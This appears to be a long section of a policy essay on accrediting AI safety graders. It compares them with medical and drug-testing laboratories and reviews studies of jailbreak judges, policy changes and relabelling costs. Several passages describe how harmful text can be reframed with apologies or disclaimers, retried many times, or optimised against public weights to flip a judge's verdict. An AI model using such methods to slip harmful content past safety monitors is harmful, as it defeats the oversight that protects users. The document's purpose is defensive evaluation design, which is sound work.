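A grader can be accredited without any cheating and still be easy to fool. Unlike a blood sample in a medical laboratory, a harmful text can be adapted to the test, because its writer can keep revising it until the grader passes it. On a forum with an automatic filter, the writer only has to check whether the message appears. A developer can also fool the grader unintentionally. If they try 50 versions of a model and release the one with the best safety score, they may have picked the version whose harmful answers the grader is worst at recognising.

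### Average error and worst-case error

A proficiency round estimates a grader's average error, or how often it is wrong on texts like the test items. Someone trying to get one message past the grader needs only a single version that works. Suppose that a grader misses 1% of harmful texts, which would be an excellent result in a round. If each new version of a message has a separate 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of n versions does so is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

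| Versions tried | Grader misses 1% | Grader misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |

These figures are for an author who rewrites at random. An author who learns from each rejection would need fewer attempts, and one who already knows the grader's weaknesses might need only a single attempt.

However, the calculation treats the verdicts on different versions as independent, which exaggerates the benefit of rewriting a message. At the opposite extreme, if a grader missed every version of 1% of messages and caught every version of the rest, rewriting would achieve nothing. Real graders probably fall in between. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, took 175 harmful answers that a small open model had correctly judged harmful and added four kinds of innocuous framing without changing the answers.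 Each kind reversed between 18% and 41% of the verdicts, and 57% were reversed by at least one kind. If the four had worked independently, that figure would have been about 80%.

Even a perfect score gives little protection. A grader that catches all 430 harmful items in a round could still miss up to 0.7% of such items, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, an author who makes 430 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one past the grader. A larger round lowers the limit, but the author can also make more attempts, and for less money. Another 430 items cost the organiser $860 at the earlier rate of $2 per item for ten people's labels, while authors need no labels because they know what they meant.

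### How graders perform on attacked models

Many attacks target a chatbot rather than a grader, but a grader usually decides whether the attack succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared such decisions with 6,642 human labels. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, both directly and with four automated attack methods. People rated the answers from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired labellers for the rest. When they reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

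They then tested four open judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier. The main comparison used 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would score 50%. Average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text but 53% according to a caption.

Accuracy depended on the attack, the model under attack and the topic. On answers from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so moving its threshold would hardly have helped. HarmBench's classifier correctly graded 45% of that model's answers to direct requests and 58% of the answers from a larger Google model. Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest for the judges raised average accuracy to 70%.

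These errors can change which attack looks most dangerous. One method, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request and looks for an answer that a judge flags. If the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 1,000, 10,000 attempts will produce about ten false successes. Schwinn and colleagues corrected each attack's reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. After this correction, Best-of-N dropped from most to least successful in one comparison. They recommend collecting several flagged answers to a request before concluding that an attack has worked.

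The "coin flip" in the title applies to an unusually hard selection of answers. A fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged every answer before people labelled it, which removed most of the plain refusals, the easiest answers to grade. If nine in ten answers are plain refusals and a judge gets 99% of those right, but only 57% of the others, its overall accuracy is still about 95%. The selection also left out any harmful answer that StrongREJECT had missed. The study is therefore better evidence about false alarms than about harmful text that a filter misses.

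The paper's description of its data also contains a mistake. It gives 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the counts imply the reverse. The counts are probably right, because the researchers also report that the number of answers falls as the harm rating rises. In that case, only about a fifth of the answers that StrongREJECT flagged were harmful. The researchers also left out hosted commercial models, partly because harmful queries often led to account suspensions, so the results may not carry over to hosted graders.

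### Verdicts that depend on an apology

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested whether features unrelated to safety can change a verdict. They asked 11 general-purpose models which of two answers was safer. In one test, the answers were the same except that one was wordier or had an added apology, fake source or friendly closing offer, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the answer with the apology by a net 97 percentage points. Command R favoured the one without it by 49 points, and the apology had almost no effect on Command R Plus.

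The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, where the two answers came from different models. Adding an apology to one model's answers changed how often judges preferred that model by up to 15 points, and by more than 2 points for nine of the 11 judges. A 15-point change could still easily determine which of two chatbots appears safer.

The larger models generally agreed more with human labels, but they were not consistently harder to sway. Proficiency testing measures agreement with human labels, so a client who chose the judge with the highest score could have chosen one that an apology easily misleads. A panel of three judges with opposing biases reduced the effect but did not remove it.

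Those models are now old. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, ran a newer test in which judges assessed one answer at a time, as graders normally do. They added nine short passages to 600 existing answers, half of them harmful and half refusals, without altering the answers. The table shows the largest share of correct "harmful" verdicts that any one passage reversed, next to how often the judge contradicted itself when it simply received the same text again:

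| Judge | Verdicts reversed | Self-contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, told to ignore tone and framing | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Most judges hardly changed, and the two vulnerable ones had different weaknesses. Asking GPT-4o-mini three times and taking the majority verdict lowered its figure only to 18.2%, so the reversals were mostly not random. Changing the model's instructions helped far more. People checked 100 reversed verdicts and confirmed that the judge was wrong in 90. In the other ten, the original label was wrong.

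Gao's results look much worse. At least one of the four kinds of framing reversed between 57% and 100% of correct verdicts for three small open judges. The 100% figure comes from only 16 answers, because that judge recognised so few harmful answers without the framing. Gao also gave the judges brief instructions that did not mention framing, while Zhou and colleagues told most of theirs to assess content, not tone. The difference between the studies suggests that robustness depends on the model and its instructions, so a client cannot infer it from tests of a similar service. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues also report in *Know Thy Judge* (2025) that small changes, such as to an answer's style, could shift a judge's error rate by up to 0.24.

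Passing a fixed list of tricks is weak evidence of robustness. In Gao's study, the four kinds of framing together reversed only 3.4% of the HarmBench classifier's correct verdicts. But when Gao used the classifier's public weights to search automatically for a short addition that would change its verdict, the search succeeded on 21 of 30 harmful answers. The weights of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b are also public, but Zhou and colleagues did not try such a search on it.

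### Tampered urine and doping

Workplace drug testing is a closer parallel to grading deceptive content than medical blood testing is, because people who take a drug test, unlike most patients, may want the laboratory to be wrong. The two main ways to cheat, according to CBS News, are handing in synthetic or animal urine and tampering with a specimen to hide drugs.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) first published rules for federal workplace drug testing in 1988. In 2001 HHS proposed adding standards for checking whether a urine specimen is valid. For instance, laboratories measure the concentration of creatinine, a waste product normally present in urine.

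Proficiency testing now covers these checks. Under HHS's *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2023), a certified facility that does initial screening must get at least 80% of the samples right for each validity test over two consecutive rounds, so it can't make up for missing one kind of tampering by catching another. Federal agencies must also mix blind samples into their employees' specimens, equal to at least 3% of the total, up to a maximum of 400 blind samples. About a tenth of the blind samples must be adulterated or substituted. The rules require these to be clear cases, so they show whether a laboratory catches crude tampering but reveal little about whether it would catch skilled tampering.

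Undetected tampering is hard to measure. According to Quest Diagnostics' *Drug Testing Index* (2026), the company identified 0.015% of urine specimens from the general US workforce as substituted in 2022, 0.11% in 2023 and 0.03% in 2025. After 2023, either fewer people cheated or more of those who cheated used substitutes that passed. The number of attacks that a grader's operator blocks is ambiguous in the same way.

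Another response was to test something harder to fake. HHS said in its 2008 guidelines that adding other types of specimen would help combat adulteration, substitution and dilution. Quest Diagnostics, which sells the tests, says that collecting hair and oral fluid is substantially more resistant to tampering than collecting urine. For graders, the equivalent would be evidence other than the text itself, such as the earlier conversation or the number of similar messages from the same account.

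Sports authorities also use checks that do not depend on detecting a drug on the day of the test. They can store samples for up to ten years and retest them with newer methods. The athlete biological passport compares athletes' blood values with their own earlier results, so it can reveal the effects of a drug that no test detects directly. If its privacy rules allow, a client could likewise save texts that a grader passed and have them graded again when someone discovers a new way to fool the old version.

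The grader's task is harder than the urine-testing laboratory's for two reasons. A laboratory can recognise a substitute without knowing how it was made because human urine has known physical properties, but genuine text has no such properties, and many harmless messages contain apologies, disclaimers or fiction. A urine donor also gets one attempt and waits for the result, whereas an author may get a verdict within a second and can try again immediately.

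### Stress-test rounds

An organiser could add a stress-test round in two parts, scored separately from the ordinary round. For the first part, it would take 200 harmful items that a grader has already caught, add several kinds of framing to them, and count the verdicts that change. It would also send the unframed originals several times, because some verdicts change by chance. The organiser should do the same with harmless items, since an operator could resist framing by flagging anything that contains a disclaimer.

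For the second part, skilled testers would try to get harmful messages past the grader, using its verdicts to improve each attempt. Suppose that two graders both catch 98% of ordinary harmful texts, and that testers get 50 messages and up to 100 attempts at each (the results are invented):

| Share of messages that got through | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 2% | 2% |
| Within 10 attempts | 8% | 40% |
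| Within 100 attempts | 24% | 90% |

An ordinary round would rate these graders equal, even though a determined author could fool B far more easily. People would have to check that every successful version is still harmful, because a tester can also get a message through by making it harmless.

The number of attempts matters because an operator can limit it. If each version has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an author who tries 300 versions has a 95% chance of success. Blocking the account after ten rejections reduces that to about 10%, but an author with 30 accounts would be back to 95%. If the grader's weights are public, the author can practise on a private copy with no limit. The organiser should therefore report results with and without the operator's usual limits. It would need the operator's agreement to do this.

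A fair comparison is harder than in an ordinary round. Schwinn and colleagues built JudgeStressTest from 971 answers that at most one of their four judges got right. Those judges are bound to do badly on it, so a new grader could look better only because it wasn't used to select the items. The items do seem to be difficult for other judges too. On answers that the other judges all got wrong, the accuracy of three of the judges fell from 51–59% to 17–30%. An organiser could select hard items using graders outside the comparison, or give testers the same number of attempts against every participant.

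The testing body should publish success rates and general types of weakness, but send the texts that fooled the graders only to the graders' operators. Publishing those texts would show people how to fool graders that had just been certified.

### New items from paid testers

Stress-test items quickly become less useful once they are public. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. The best model overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, scored 91.0% on prompts from public datasets but 33.8% on 145 new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B scored only 6.5 points lower on the new prompts.

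Young suggests that the guard models may have learned the public prompts in training. But the new prompts were also deliberately difficult, with many disguised as business or research requests. Because 135 of the 145 were harmful, a lenient grader would do especially badly on them. The 57-point drop therefore cannot be attributed to memorisation alone, though it does show how misleading a score on familiar items can be.

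An organiser could pay testers for each new text that fools a grader, once a panel confirms that the text is harmful. With a bounty of $50 and ten labels per text, 200 new items would cost about $10,400, including $10,000 in bounties. Testers would concentrate on whichever grader was easiest to fool, so the organiser should set a separate budget for each one. It should also pay less for minor variations on a known trick, because otherwise it might pay repeatedly for examples of the same weakness.

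The operator needs some of these texts to improve its grader, but could train the grader to recognise only those texts. The organiser could disclose half and keep the rest for the next round. If the grader then caught 95% of the disclosed texts and only 30% of the withheld ones, the operator would have taught it to recognise the examples without fixing the weakness they exploit.

### Worst categories and a certificate's limits

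A grader's resistance to framing can also vary by category. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the passage that reversed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts overall reversed 46% of those on disinformation but none of the 17 on malware and hacking. For someone trying to spread disinformation, only the 46% matters. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which presents a Chinese-language test of safety judges, recommends that reports break down errors at least by category and by how the text was altered.

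However, the worst result out of many is partly bad luck. If a grader catches exactly 90% of harmful items in all 13 categories, and each category has 33 items, its lowest score will typically be about 82%. The follow-up test proposed for suspensions would show whether the lowest-scoring category is a real weakness. The organiser should retest the most successful kind of framing in the same way.

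A certificate can make the remaining uncertainty clear. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proposes a standard reliability card for safety judges. It reports that some judges change their verdicts when someone rewords a policy without changing its meaning, so a certificate should identify the exact policy text. The certificate should also give the number of attempts in the stress test, the kinds of alteration and whether the testers had access to the model's weights.

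The certificate should then list what the organiser did not test. For example, it might state that testers made up to 100 attempts at each of 50 English messages and got 24% of them through, but did not test other languages, multi-turn conversations or kinds of harm that appeared after the round. The list cannot include attacks that nobody has thought of yet, so the accreditor should be able to reopen a certificate between rounds when someone reports a new weakness. Operators should also have to quote the stress-test result wherever they advertise the ordinary score.

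## When harmful content and its definition change

A certificate can go out of date even if the grader stays the same and nobody is trying to fool it, because people keep inventing harmful expressions and rewriting the policies that define harm. A laboratory's glucose results from different years are comparable because glucose is the same substance every year. This difference is the second serious weakness in the comparison between graders and laboratories, after deliberate deception.

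### Three kinds of change

New harmful content can appear under an unchanged policy. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) gives an example from the 2019 debate about migrants at the southern US border, when people used new words, such as "caravandals", that moderation systems did not recognize. The labels in an older control set would still be correct, but a grader could score as well as before on that set and miss the new insult.

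Alloula and colleagues tested AI judges on 194 English prompts that depend on slang or events too recent for most of the judges to have learned. One prompt asks why people online keep saying "learn Chinese", a way of telling a poor player to expect a transfer to China. The judges' average F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.57. It rose by 0.06 when the researchers added a short explanation of the new expression. An organiser should add such explanations to test items only if clients also send them. Otherwise, the score would be higher than clients can expect.

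A policy can also change while the content stays the same. On 7 January 2025, Meta rewrote its hate speech rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) quotes a new clause that permits allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. Users may therefore call gay people mentally ill (Fortune, 2025), although Holocaust denial is still banned. A control item that calls gay people mentally ill would need a different label after that date.

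Different policies can apply at the same time. Alloula and colleagues note that a request about alcohol is unsafe in many Arabic-speaking countries but acceptable elsewhere. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a service whose clients choose the harm categories and threshold for each request, so a bank and a fiction site can correctly get different verdicts on the same text. National law can add another standard. Sharma argues that Meta's new rules probably breach its duties under the UK's Online Safety Act (*Meta's recent changes to its hateful conduct community standards place marginalised groups*, 2025).

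### How a correct update can look like drift

Suppose a control set has 200 texts, 100 of them harmful under the policy in force when people labelled them. Two identical graders each flag 90 of the harmful texts and pass 95 of the harmless ones. A new policy then permits ten of the 90 texts they flagged. One operator updates its grader, which now passes those ten and treats the rest as before, while the other operator changes nothing.

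| Grader | Labels | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated | Old | 80% | 95% | 87.5% |
| Unchanged | Old | 90% | 95% | 92.5% |
| Updated | New | 89% | 95% | 92.5% |
| Unchanged | New | 89% | 86% | 87.5% |

Only 5% of the labels are out of date, but that is enough to make the wrong grader look better. The outdated labels would also make monitoring results misleading. With Li's method for detecting a changed judge, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would typically trigger an alarm after about 90 harmful control items. The grader would have changed, but the client might mistake a correct update for a fault.

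The organiser can look for a pattern in the verdicts that changed. If all ten texts fall under one recently revised clause, a policy update probably explains the changes. But a fault can also be confined to one topic, so someone still has to check the texts against the current policy.

### Changing cut-offs in medicine

Medical laboratories have a similar problem when they test whether an antibiotic works against a particular bacterium. In a common method, the laboratory places a disc of the antibiotic on a plate of the bacteria and measures the clear zone around it. Published cut-offs determine whether the bacterium is classed as susceptible, intermediate or resistant. The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), whose cut-offs many countries use, updates its guidelines every year.

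*Impact of Outdated Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI) Breakpoint Implementation* (Goyal, Gangar and colleagues, 2026) applied old and new cut-offs to the same measurements from a hospital in Delhi. For the antibiotic tobramycin and the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, the minimum inhibition zone for a susceptible result rose from 15 to 19 millimetres in 2023. The new cut-off reduced the number of samples classed as susceptible from 326 to 240 out of 529.

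Laboratories adopt new cut-offs at different times. *Changing times* cites a study in which about one in three California laboratories used outdated cut-offs, and notes that many take at least a year to adopt new ones. Nkwata, England and colleagues (2024), in *Uptake of Revised CLSI Breakpoints and Potential Impact among Hospitals*, warn that uneven adoption makes hospitals' figures harder to compare. Up-to-date laboratories may also follow different standards. *Improvements in antimicrobial reporting in Australian and New Zealand laboratories* reports that, of 62 laboratories in a 2023 survey, 27 used European cut-offs, 16 used CLSI's, five used an Australian system and 14 used a mixture.

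A laboratory that has kept its measurements can reinterpret them whenever the cut-offs change. A grader's flag, however, is already an interpretation, so a client usually has to resubmit the text to get a verdict under a new policy. A saved confidence score helps if only the threshold has changed, but not if the category has been redefined.

### How fast a scheme needs to move

The list of compulsory laboratory tests has changed much more slowly than the antibiotic cut-offs. CMS did not propose a major revision of its 1992 regulations until February 2019. It issued the final rule in July 2022, and the new testing requirements took effect two years later. Troponin tests, which help diagnose heart attacks, were not routine before 1992 but had been in regular use for years when CMS proposed adding them. CMS used 2009 data to estimate how often laboratories ran each test, and those data were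 15 years old when the requirements took effect. The pandemic explains only part of the delay, since CMS extended its usual three-year deadline for a final rule by one year.

In the meantime, laboratories checked the newer tests twice a year, as required, and many also bought proficiency testing voluntarily. CMS made proficiency testing compulsory only for newer tests that several programmes already covered, so voluntary schemes had already shown that it was feasible.

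An organiser can also be too cautious to test anything the law doesn't name. CMS found that programmes generally tested only the organisms that the regulations gave as examples, so it proposed replacing these examples with broad groups so that programmes would feel free to include newly important organisms. A law on graders could likewise name broad harm categories and leave the organiser to choose the items and policy versions.

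The faster labels go out of date, the more often the organiser should revise them. Suppose 1% became outdated each month, which is an invented rate. About 4% would be wrong after four months, when the next round was due, and about 48% after 65 months, the time from CMS's proposal to the new requirements. The organiser should therefore check its labels before every round and add new expressions within weeks. It could review the list of harm categories once a year.

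### Whether graders follow a new definition

A grader given a new policy may not follow it. In tests by Alloula and colleagues, judges made only about a third of the verdict changes that the altered policies required. Besides the policy that reversed the usual rules on self-harm and sexual content, the researchers tried a stricter one that treated even neutral information about a harmful subject as unsafe. People had already labeled each prompt by subject and severity, so the researchers could work out the correct verdicts under each policy.

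The judges' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on the multilingual prompts fell from 67.2% under the ordinary policy to 57.5% and 54.1% under the altered ones. Guessing would give 50%. The drop was smaller when they judged chatbots' answers, from 72.6% to about 69% and 68%.

The judges followed a new definition much better when it was unrelated to harm. When the researchers told them that only ball sports were unsafe, most sorted texts about sport and other subjects with over 95% accuracy. This suggests that judges do poorly mainly when a policy conflicts with the idea of harm they learned in training. The more accurate judges were not consistently better at following altered policies, so a good score in an ordinary round is little evidence that a grader will adapt to the next policy change.

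*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* found a much stronger response to a change in policy. Five AI judges assessed 200 records of AI agents' actions under a strict and a lenient version of one policy. Switching to the lenient version changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and all but one of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe.

These judges were clearly reacting to the policy, but not necessarily applying it correctly. A judge that flagged everything under the strict version and passed everything under the lenient one would also change its verdicts in the right direction. In the researchers' sample of 300 records from this dataset, people's strict and lenient labels differed for half. If the 200 records had the same mix, about 100 verdicts should have changed, but DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 141 and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 64. Moving a policy's exceptions to the front,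 without changing its meaning, also altered up to 9.1% of a judge's verdicts beyond its normal variation. An operator that rewrites one clause could therefore cause errors on texts that the clause doesn't cover.

The two studies used different judges, texts and policies, so it is unclear why their results differ so much. Guard models may be especially poor at adapting to a new policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky. On 1,000 random posts, the guard model Llama Guard had an F1 score of 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and giving Llama Guard the full policy did not close the gap. For general models, adding detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. Only 27 of the 1,000 posts were harmful, so a few different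 verdicts could change these scores noticeably. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found that existing image graders also performed poorly when the policy changed.

When the definition of harmful content changes, an operator may have to adapt the model as well as its instructions. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026), two guard models detected violations of an added rule at a rate about 12 percentage points lower than violations of rules they had learned in training. The added rule banned agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if the answer itself contained nothing harmful. A small add-on that read the models' internal states and corrected likely errors reduced the gap to less than two points on one dataset. Clients of a hosted grader cannot install such an add-on themselves.

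After a policy change, the organiser should report results separately for the items whose labels changed. In the earlier example, the updated grader would get all ten of these items right, while the unchanged grader would get them all wrong. Ten items are too few for less extreme cases, since a score of eight out of ten would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. With 100 items, the margin would be about 8 points, and labelling them would cost about $200 at the earlier rate of $2 each.

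### Dated policies and relabelling

Each label should include the policy's date and the clause that supports the label. Meta publishes a dated change log, which Sharma used to identify the January 2025 changes, but the organiser should keep its own copy of every version in case a page disappears.

Recording dates and policy clauses with the labels makes relabelling much cheaper. Relabelling the whole 5,200-text round described earlier would cost about $10,400, but if a change affected only one of the 13 categories, the organiser could relabel 400 texts for $800. It should include that category's harmless texts, because a stricter policy may make some of them harmful. It should also check a sample from other categories, since a text that one clause now permits may still break another.

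The labellers also need time to learn the policy. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,298 in Meta's. At 250 words a minute, ten people would need about 17 hours in total to read Meta's, which would add about $210 to the cost of labelling.

The organiser could save some of this work by having people record what a text contains as well as whether it is harmful. Alloula and colleagues could calculate labels for a new policy from their records of subject and severity. This works only if the new policy depends on things people have already recorded. A rule that exempted satire, for example, would require someone to read the texts again.

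The organiser should keep the old labels too, because some graders may still apply the old policy. Operators need time to adapt, and *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* describes a choice between changing slowly, making mistakes and relying heavily on human reviewers. For one round after a change, the organiser could publish scores under both versions of the policy and base penalties only on items whose label is the same under both.

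### Linking one round to the next

New items keep a scheme up to date but make its rounds harder to compare. If a grader catches 92% of harmful items in spring and 84% of new ones in autumn, it may have got worse, or the new items may be harder. The organiser can repeat some of the spring items in autumn if their labels are still correct. But the operator has seen those items and may have trained the grader on them.

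A guard model with published weights provides a second check. The organiser can run the same copy in every round, so a large change in its score must come from the items. The results might look like this:

| | Spring items in spring | Same items in autumn | New items in autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted grader | 92% | 92% | 84% |
| Organiser's fixed model | 85% | 85% | 77% |

The fixed model also does eight points worse on the new items, so they are probably harder. If the fixed model had caught 85% of them, that would have suggested that the hosted grader had probably got worse, and that training on the spring items might have hidden the decline. With 430 items in each set, the margin of error on the fixed model's eight-point drop is about 5 points, and much smaller sets could not reliably detect a drop of that size.

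The fixed model never learns new slang, so items containing it look harder than they are for an up-to-date grader. The organiser should leave those items out of this comparison and report them separately.

### Retiring items and setting expiry dates

Test texts become less useful as operators see them repeatedly. The organiser could replace a third of the 5,200 texts in each of three rounds a year, so that no text stayed in use for more than three rounds. Labelling the new texts would cost about $10,400 a year, compared with $31,200 for replacing the whole set every round. The organiser should retire a text sooner if it leaks or if one of its words takes on a new meaning. It could publish retired texts with their labels and labelling dates for developers to use in training.

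Results need an expiry date as well. At the invented rate of 1% a month, 5% of the labels behind a result would be outdated after about five months, the same share as in the example where the wrong grader looked better. A result could therefore expire after five months, which would give the operator a month after the next round was due to get a new result. Results for explicit threats could last longer than those for hate speech, where new expressions appear often. A major policy change should immediately invalidate results for the categories it affects, even if the operator has not changed the grader.
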